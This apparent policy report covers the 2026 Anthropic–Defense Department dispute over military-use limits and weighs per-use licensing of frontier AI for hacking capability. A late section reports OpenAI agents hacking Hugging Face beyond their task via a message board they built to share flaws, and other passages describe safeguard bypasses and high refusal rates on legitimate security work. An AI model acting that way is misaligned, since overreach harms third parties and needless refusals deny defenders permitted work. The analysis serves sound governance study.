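The export licence of June 2026 restricted who could use Claude. Another dispute, over Anthropic's own restrictions on military use, had begun in autumn 2025. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk" and excluded its products. A federal judge in California struck down one version of the label in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

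The two sides disagreed about who may add limits on the military beyond existing law: the developer through its contracts, the executive through its own policies, or only Congress. Neither side argued that the military should be free to break the law.

### Two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since 2025 they have had a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed more than the public version's, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They permitted any use they did not forbid, unlike a positive list. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had not treated the limits in these terms as a security risk, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

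That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Police can already look up one car in the commercial database of vehicle locations that Friedman describes, for example, and a capable model might follow thousands at once. Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could resolve the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

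Citing national security, the government rejected any restriction, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The two sides also clashed over exceptions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Anthropic would have had to approve uses case by case during military operations. Michael's objection was fair, because nobody elected the company and an officer it turned down could not have appealed to a judge. An emergency rule like Title III's would have let the department act first and seek approval afterwards, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to approve.

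### From ultimatum to exclusion

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

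Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department allowed itself up to six months to switch to something else.

The formal designation followed on March 3 and rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a news site that follows AI disputes, says press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic said the department had misunderstood the episode. The day after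 the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
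| Must it be hostile? | Yes: sabotage or other subversion | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The refused contract term was the reason |
| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had backed away from its main claim. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The department's only remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company. Lin concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of it. She added that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

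In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. It held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," while accepting that the company's intentions might be noble.

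The majority also rejected a narrower remedy, in which Hegseth would have examined which uses of Claude were risky and excluded only those. The judges held that he could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude", even though the dispute was about two uses.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats.

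The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws. The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin interpreted, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading. The rulings do differ on why the government acted. The refused clause explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Lin found that he had no authority to give that order.

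The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, weighing the harm to "a single private company" against court interference with military supply in wartime. Lin's ruling still blocks the other measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until then, a developer that writes use limits into a military contract has little protection if the Secretary decides the limits are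 a security risk.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress notes. The excerpts published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow use for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused. They also bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

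The surveillance term comes close to what Anthropic wanted. The weapons term is much weaker, because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids. If the department changed its policy to require less human control, the contract would allow more without an amendment. OpenAI says it also kept its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

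### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The most relevant department policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not specify which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

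Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before they reach troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

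- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft against objects;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

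The directive requires case-by-case approval of weapons by named officials, with a short list of exceptions. It resembles the wiretap rules that attorneys general wrote for themselves before 1968, since every approver works for the department that wants the weapon and the Secretary can rewrite the directive. Congress has added a little outside supervision by requiring the department to report changes to the directive and, each year, its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to surveillance of Americans or to software that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strike.

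### Maven and the problem of visibility

Maven, a targeting system built by the contractor Palantir, is software of that kind. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

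Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

His ignorance fits the evidence in the California case. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and Lin described its military limits as purely contractual because the company has no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Officers may also get Claude through a contractor such as Palantir. Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach only from the customer that committed it or from the press, whereas the New Orleans council at least had reports it could read.

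Anthropic's terms might not have covered the Minab strike even if the company could have seen everything about it. If an officer approved the target, the strike was not autonomous warfare, however much the officer relied on the software. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but because many officers work at once, only the department's own records could show how long anyone spent on each.

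### Contract or statute

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 to put both of Anthropic's limits into law. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

The government's case against Anthropic is a good argument for such a law. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A statute would meet both objections, because elected legislators would write it and it would change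 what is lawful. The limit would then apply under every contract with an "all lawful uses" clause, whichever company had signed it. Anthropic's limits bound only one supplier, and the department had a replacement within a day. Congressional committees and inspectors general can also demand classified records that a developer never sees.

The main difficulty is drafting the laws. A law against any weapon that picks its own targets would ban the ship defences that Directive 3000.09 exempts because no sailor can approve each shot at a swarm of missiles. "Mass surveillance" would also need a definition, which the agencies would interpret in secret, as the Justice Department did with "divulge" after 1934. A president at war would probably claim the kind of exception that Roosevelt claimed in 1940. Limits based on a model's reliability would also go out of date with each new model, and a company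 can revise its terms much faster than Congress can amend a law.

Contracts also don't need a president's signature. But the events of 2026 suggest that they work only while the customer tolerates them, and they leave the developer unsure whether the customer is complying. A statute without mandatory reports would leave the same uncertainty, so the reporting duty may matter as much as the ban. Slotkin's bill will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it, and a new version would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

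## Would per-use licensing work for frontier AI?

Per-use licensing could probably work for organizations that use frontier AI openly, such as hospitals, banks and security companies. It would do much less to stop criminals, who can download a model a few months behind the best ones and run it in private.

The case for it depends on six premises:

1. Legislators can name the dangerous uses in advance.
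2. Someone accountable can see which use is taking place.
3. The gatekeeper can cope with the volume.
4. Someone finds breaches and punishes them.
5. Nobody can get the same result from a person or company that the law does not bind.
6. The list of permitted uses changes only by open decision.

### How earlier laws did

| | Gatekeeper | List then and now | Refusals | Main workaround | Public record |
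|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps | A judge | 24 kinds of crime in 1968; 31 amendments by 2018 | 44 in about 73,000 applications, 1968 to 2018 | Ordinary warrants for stored messages | Yearly reports with many prosecutors' figures missing |
| Foreign intelligence | A secret court | One order per target in 1978; yearly categories as well from 2008 | One category in 2025, approved after changes | Searching collected messages for Americans without a warrant | Yearly counts; some court opinions still secret |
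| Commercial drones | The FAA | Individual exemptions in 2014; a general rule since 2016 | 73% of requests to waive operating limits | Flying without permission | A list of permit holders, but few checks on flights |
| Police drones in Florida | A judge for warrants; otherwise the police | 3 exceptions in 2013; 7 now | No figures | The urgent-need exception, which officers interpret | None required |
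| Face searches in New Orleans | A police supervisor | A ban in 2020; 39 violent crimes from 2022 | 1 of 15 | Alerts from a private camera network | Quarterly reports that left out the alerts |

Wiretapping comes closest to meeting the six premises. Congress listed the crimes that qualify, a judge decides on each tap, and every change to the list took a public vote. But judges made only about 3,000 of these decisions nationwide in 2025, when the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. Foreign intelligence surveillance has hundreds of thousands of targets, and most of them are covered by categories approved yearly instead of individual orders.

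The laws were weakest at catching breaches and blocking workarounds. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, and Virginia police departments that had used facial recognition reported nothing. In both cases the people using the technology kept the records. In New Orleans, officers got their matches through a channel that the records did not cover.

Granick and colleagues warn campaigners against automatically copying Title III when writing rules for new surveillance tools, and they think some tools may be too dangerous to be acceptable under any rules. Some uses of AI, such as attacks on hospital computers, fit that description, but they are already crimes, so licensing matters for work that helps both defenders and thieves.

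### Can legislators name the dangerous uses?

Police use wiretaps for one purpose, but people use frontier models for many, including homework, tax returns, personal letters and protein design. If the law banned every use not on a list of permitted uses, students could not use a model for essays until Congress added them. A workable law would allow most uses by default and require permission only in a few dangerous areas, each with its own list of permitted uses.

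OpenAI already has a list of permitted and prohibited uses for the security workers it vets, which suggests that such lists are possible for computer hacking. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), these workers can use OpenAI's models to find and rank flaws, analyse malware and check repairs. OpenAI's safeguards still block them from stealing passwords, spreading malware or breaking into other people's systems.

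A statutory list would be harder to keep current. Congress amended the wiretap list about once every 19 months between 1968 and 2018, but open-weight models have recently matched the hacking abilities of closed models within four to seven months. An entry that named a particular ability could be out of date long before Congress amended it. Legislators could instead name the dangerous areas in the statute and let an agency revise the entries after public notice. The agency would still be deciding in public, whereas OpenAI can change its own list whenever it likes.

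The agency would also need evidence about what goes wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's SB 53 partly because its disclosure rules produce such evidence while policymakers are still uncertain. An agency could use incident reports under that law to decide which uses to add or remove.

### Can anyone see the use?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually see what customers ask the model to do. The developer is in much the same position as Maine's motor vehicle bureau, which logs the face searches it runs for police.

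Developers can't always see how their models are used, though. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) mentions customers whose data the company doesn't keep, and customers who use its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who is asking or why. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models in those settings. A law could go further and make logging a condition of every licence.

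Even a complete log doesn't show whether a request to find a program's flaws came from the program's owner or a thief. A developer may also be reluctant to report a paying customer, so an outside auditor would need access to the logs. But a regulator that could read everyone's requests would be running a surveillance system far larger than any wiretap, so its access should be limited to the licensed uses.

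### Could the gatekeeper cope?

If people and programs sent frontier models five billion requests a day and officials reviewed one in 100,000, the officials would make 50,000 decisions a day. That is about 29 times the number of wiretaps that American judges authorized in all of 2025.

The table converts this into the number of full-time reviewers needed, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year. The three-minute figure is the median time Utah judges took to review a search warrant application. The other times are assumptions.

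| What officials decide | Decisions | Time for each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, read quickly | 50,000 a day | 3 minutes | About 460 |
| Requests, read carefully | 50,000 a day | 30 minutes | About 4,600 |
| Organizations, one licence each | 10,000 a year | 40 hours | 200 |
| Organizations, five licences each | 50,000 a year | 40 hours | 1,000 |

A government could hire 460 reviewers, but they would struggle to find the right requests to read. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, or 5,000 a day. A filter that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would flag 4,950 dangerous requests and about five million harmless ones each day. The reviewers could read only 1% of the flagged requests, so in practice software would make nearly all the decisions.

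Licensing organizations looks much more manageable. In April OpenAI was expanding its own vetting to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so 10,000 is a reasonable guess for the number of organizations that would seek a licence for hacking. Two hundred reviewers would be enough to question each applicant properly. The agency would also need auditors to avoid the mistake of the FAA, which granted thousands of drone exemptions without checking whether the holders obeyed them. Auditing one licence holder in ten for 80 hours each would take another 40 people.

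### What would punish a breach?

If police tap a phone unlawfully, a court can exclude the recordings, so police may gain nothing from breaking the rule. No equivalent remedy exists after someone has used AI to steal a hospital's records. Penalties for AI misuse therefore have to deter people, or cut off offenders' access before they do more harm.

Losing a licence would be a serious penalty for a security company whose clients expect it to use the best tools, but it would mean little to someone using a stolen account. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to adopt stronger login protection, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

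The law would also have to penalize developers that ignore misuse and to require officials to read the reports they receive. The FAA did not routinely read drone operators' monthly reports.

### One use under four kinds of licence

Suppose a three-person security company wants to use AI to search for flaws in another company's video-call program. The same search could help the maker repair the flaws or help an attacker break in. A law could require permission for each request, for each customer and its purpose, for a dangerous capability, or for a sector of the economy.

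Licensing each request would mean having software judge every message the company sent. OpenAI's own examples show the limits of this approach, because identical requests got different responses depending only on the user's level of access. When a user asked for a working attack on a published flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refused, but the version for vetted defenders wrote one. When a user asked to run the attack on a live server, the defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger checks on the user, carried it out.

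Filters based only on the request would also frustrate the company. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. A middle tier of defenders gets Sol without its system-level filters, but that version still answered only 2%, so the model's training seems to account for most of the refusals.

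If a licence covered a customer and its purpose, the company would apply once, naming the video program, promising to test attacks only on its own machines, and agreeing to report any flaws to the maker. The agency could check the company's past work and grant a six-month licence. This is the closest equivalent to a wiretap order, which names a crime and a period. It also lets the company show that the maker welcomes outside testing, which a filter could not detect.

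OpenAI already decides who gets its restricted models, though the company doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." A public agency would at least have to publish its criteria and justify its decisions in court if challenged.

The law could let people use AI to find software flaws without a licence, but require one for AI that turns a flaw into a working attack by itself. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, draws a similar line in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that only the restricted Mythos models, not Fable, could build fully autonomous attacks. Under such a law, the three-person company might need no licence for most of its work.

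Measuring a model's capability would be difficult. OpenAI said the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse less often. Regulators would therefore have to test what a model can do after someone has bypassed its refusals. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the licence by training the model to refuse.

Under sector-based licensing, existing regulators would license AI uses in their own industries. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has already reviewed how firms use and prepare for models with hacking abilities. But the video program runs in banks, hospitals and schools, and the three-person company belongs to none of those sectors. The ESRB (2026), an EU board that monitors risks to the financial system, warned that no fully effective framework exists for the cyber risks these models pose. It said any solution would need to involve software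 providers and open-source maintainers as well as financial authorities.

Sector licensing fits uses whose harm stays mostly within one industry, such as sorting emergency patients or assessing loans. For hacking, the most practical design would use capability to determine when someone needs a licence, and the licence would name the customer and the purpose. Request filters would still help block obvious misuse between audits.

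### Can people just download another model?

In general ability, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only public models, so the gap to developers' private models may be longer.

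The gap in hacking seems wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) measured the gap again in October, after the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3.

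On some tasks the lead is much shorter. In June, OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym tests whether models can find known flaws, so it is a weaker measure of their ability to invent new attacks.

Safeguards on open-weight models don't make up for the lack of control over their use. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers had similar results with earlier models. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight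 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a head start of a few months still helps defenders. Those with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Z.ai itself said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

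Finding flaws early is useful only if people install the fixes in time. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The published fixes showed the model where the flaws were, so licence holders who find flaws would need to coordinate with software makers on when to publish the fixes.

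The United States could forbid its own companies to release open weights, but that would remove Ergo and leave Kimi, which is about three months ahead of Ergo. American researchers would also lose models they can study closely and run privately. No national law can satisfy the fifth premise for hackers.

Per-use licensing can come much closer to working for legitimate organizations. If a law requires a hospital to get a licence before AI sorts its emergency patients, the hospital needs one whichever model it uses, just as Title III binds police whatever equipment they use to listen. Inspectors can also visit the hospital. This is a good reason to license uses instead of models when users can be located and have something to lose by breaking the law.

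### What if an agent does something else?

A customer may have permission for a task, but an AI agent chooses the many actions it takes to carry out that task. AISI tests agents on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. A single step, such as logging in to the next machine, can look like routine maintenance, so a filter that checks one action at a time may miss the attack.

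Agents can also attack systems that have nothing to do with their task. In August, OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees said the agents had created a message board where they shared information about flaws, which helped them break in. OpenAI was running these agents itself, so a law that licensed only customers would not have applied. Per-use licensing would have to cover developers' internal use too.

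A licence could control an agent by limiting which systems it can reach. The three-person company's agent might get access only to a test copy of the video program, with every connection logged somewhere the agent cannot alter. An auditor could then check what the agent connected to without working out why. These conditions would not contain an agent that can escape the test environment, so the company would also have to watch for escapes and report them. Use is therefore harder to monitor with agents than with a person typing questions, so licences for agents should start with narrower permissions.

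### Who would get permission?

Critics of licensing worry that officials would favour well-connected companies. Developers already face this complaint about their own vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos before the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

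The government hasn't been obviously fairer. In June, while Anthropic's models were offline because of the export letter, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber with little political pushback. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) questioned what had really triggered the administration's concern about Anthropic. OpenAI limited its model to vetted defenders, which may explain why officials treated it differently from Fable, but not why they treated it differently from Mythos, which was also restricted.

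The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody has published criteria for the "trusted partners" in Trump's June order. It also criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what a partner does, and that federally funded research centres check the tests. A licensing law could include both ideas, along with written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. These rules wouldn't remove politics from licensing, but they would give a rejected company a way to prove that politics influenced the decision.

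### Would it restrict speech?

Requiring people to get permission before asking a model a question comes close to licensing what they may read or say. If *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* is right that the First Amendment does not rule out all licensing, whether a licensing rule is constitutional depends largely on the kind of licence.

Licensing each request would be the hardest to defend, because officials or their software would judge the content of millions of private questions. A licence to run attacks against live computers is easier to defend, since it regulates what someone does to a machine. Attack code falls in between, because researchers publish it to explain flaws but someone else can run it. A careful law would leave published research alone and focus on systems that carry out attacks.

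### Could small firms afford it?

R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that small firms tend to lose out under tiered access, whether a company or a regulator decides who gets access. A simple calculation supports this concern. If each application took 40 hours, the three-person company could easily manage one. If it needed a separate licence for each of 30 clients, it would spend 1,200 hours a year on paperwork, a fifth of its working time.

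A standing permission would solve much of this. One licence could cover every client that had agreed in writing to a test, and firms could search their own code without a licence. Such a licence would meet Biber and Ruhl's criteria for general permits, and the FAA took much the same approach to drones.

Rules that restrict too much would hurt defenders of every size. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organized against the June export restrictions. He said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". An agency that took months to answer applications could have the same effect, so the law should set a deadline for each decision and let routine defensive work begin while an application is pending.
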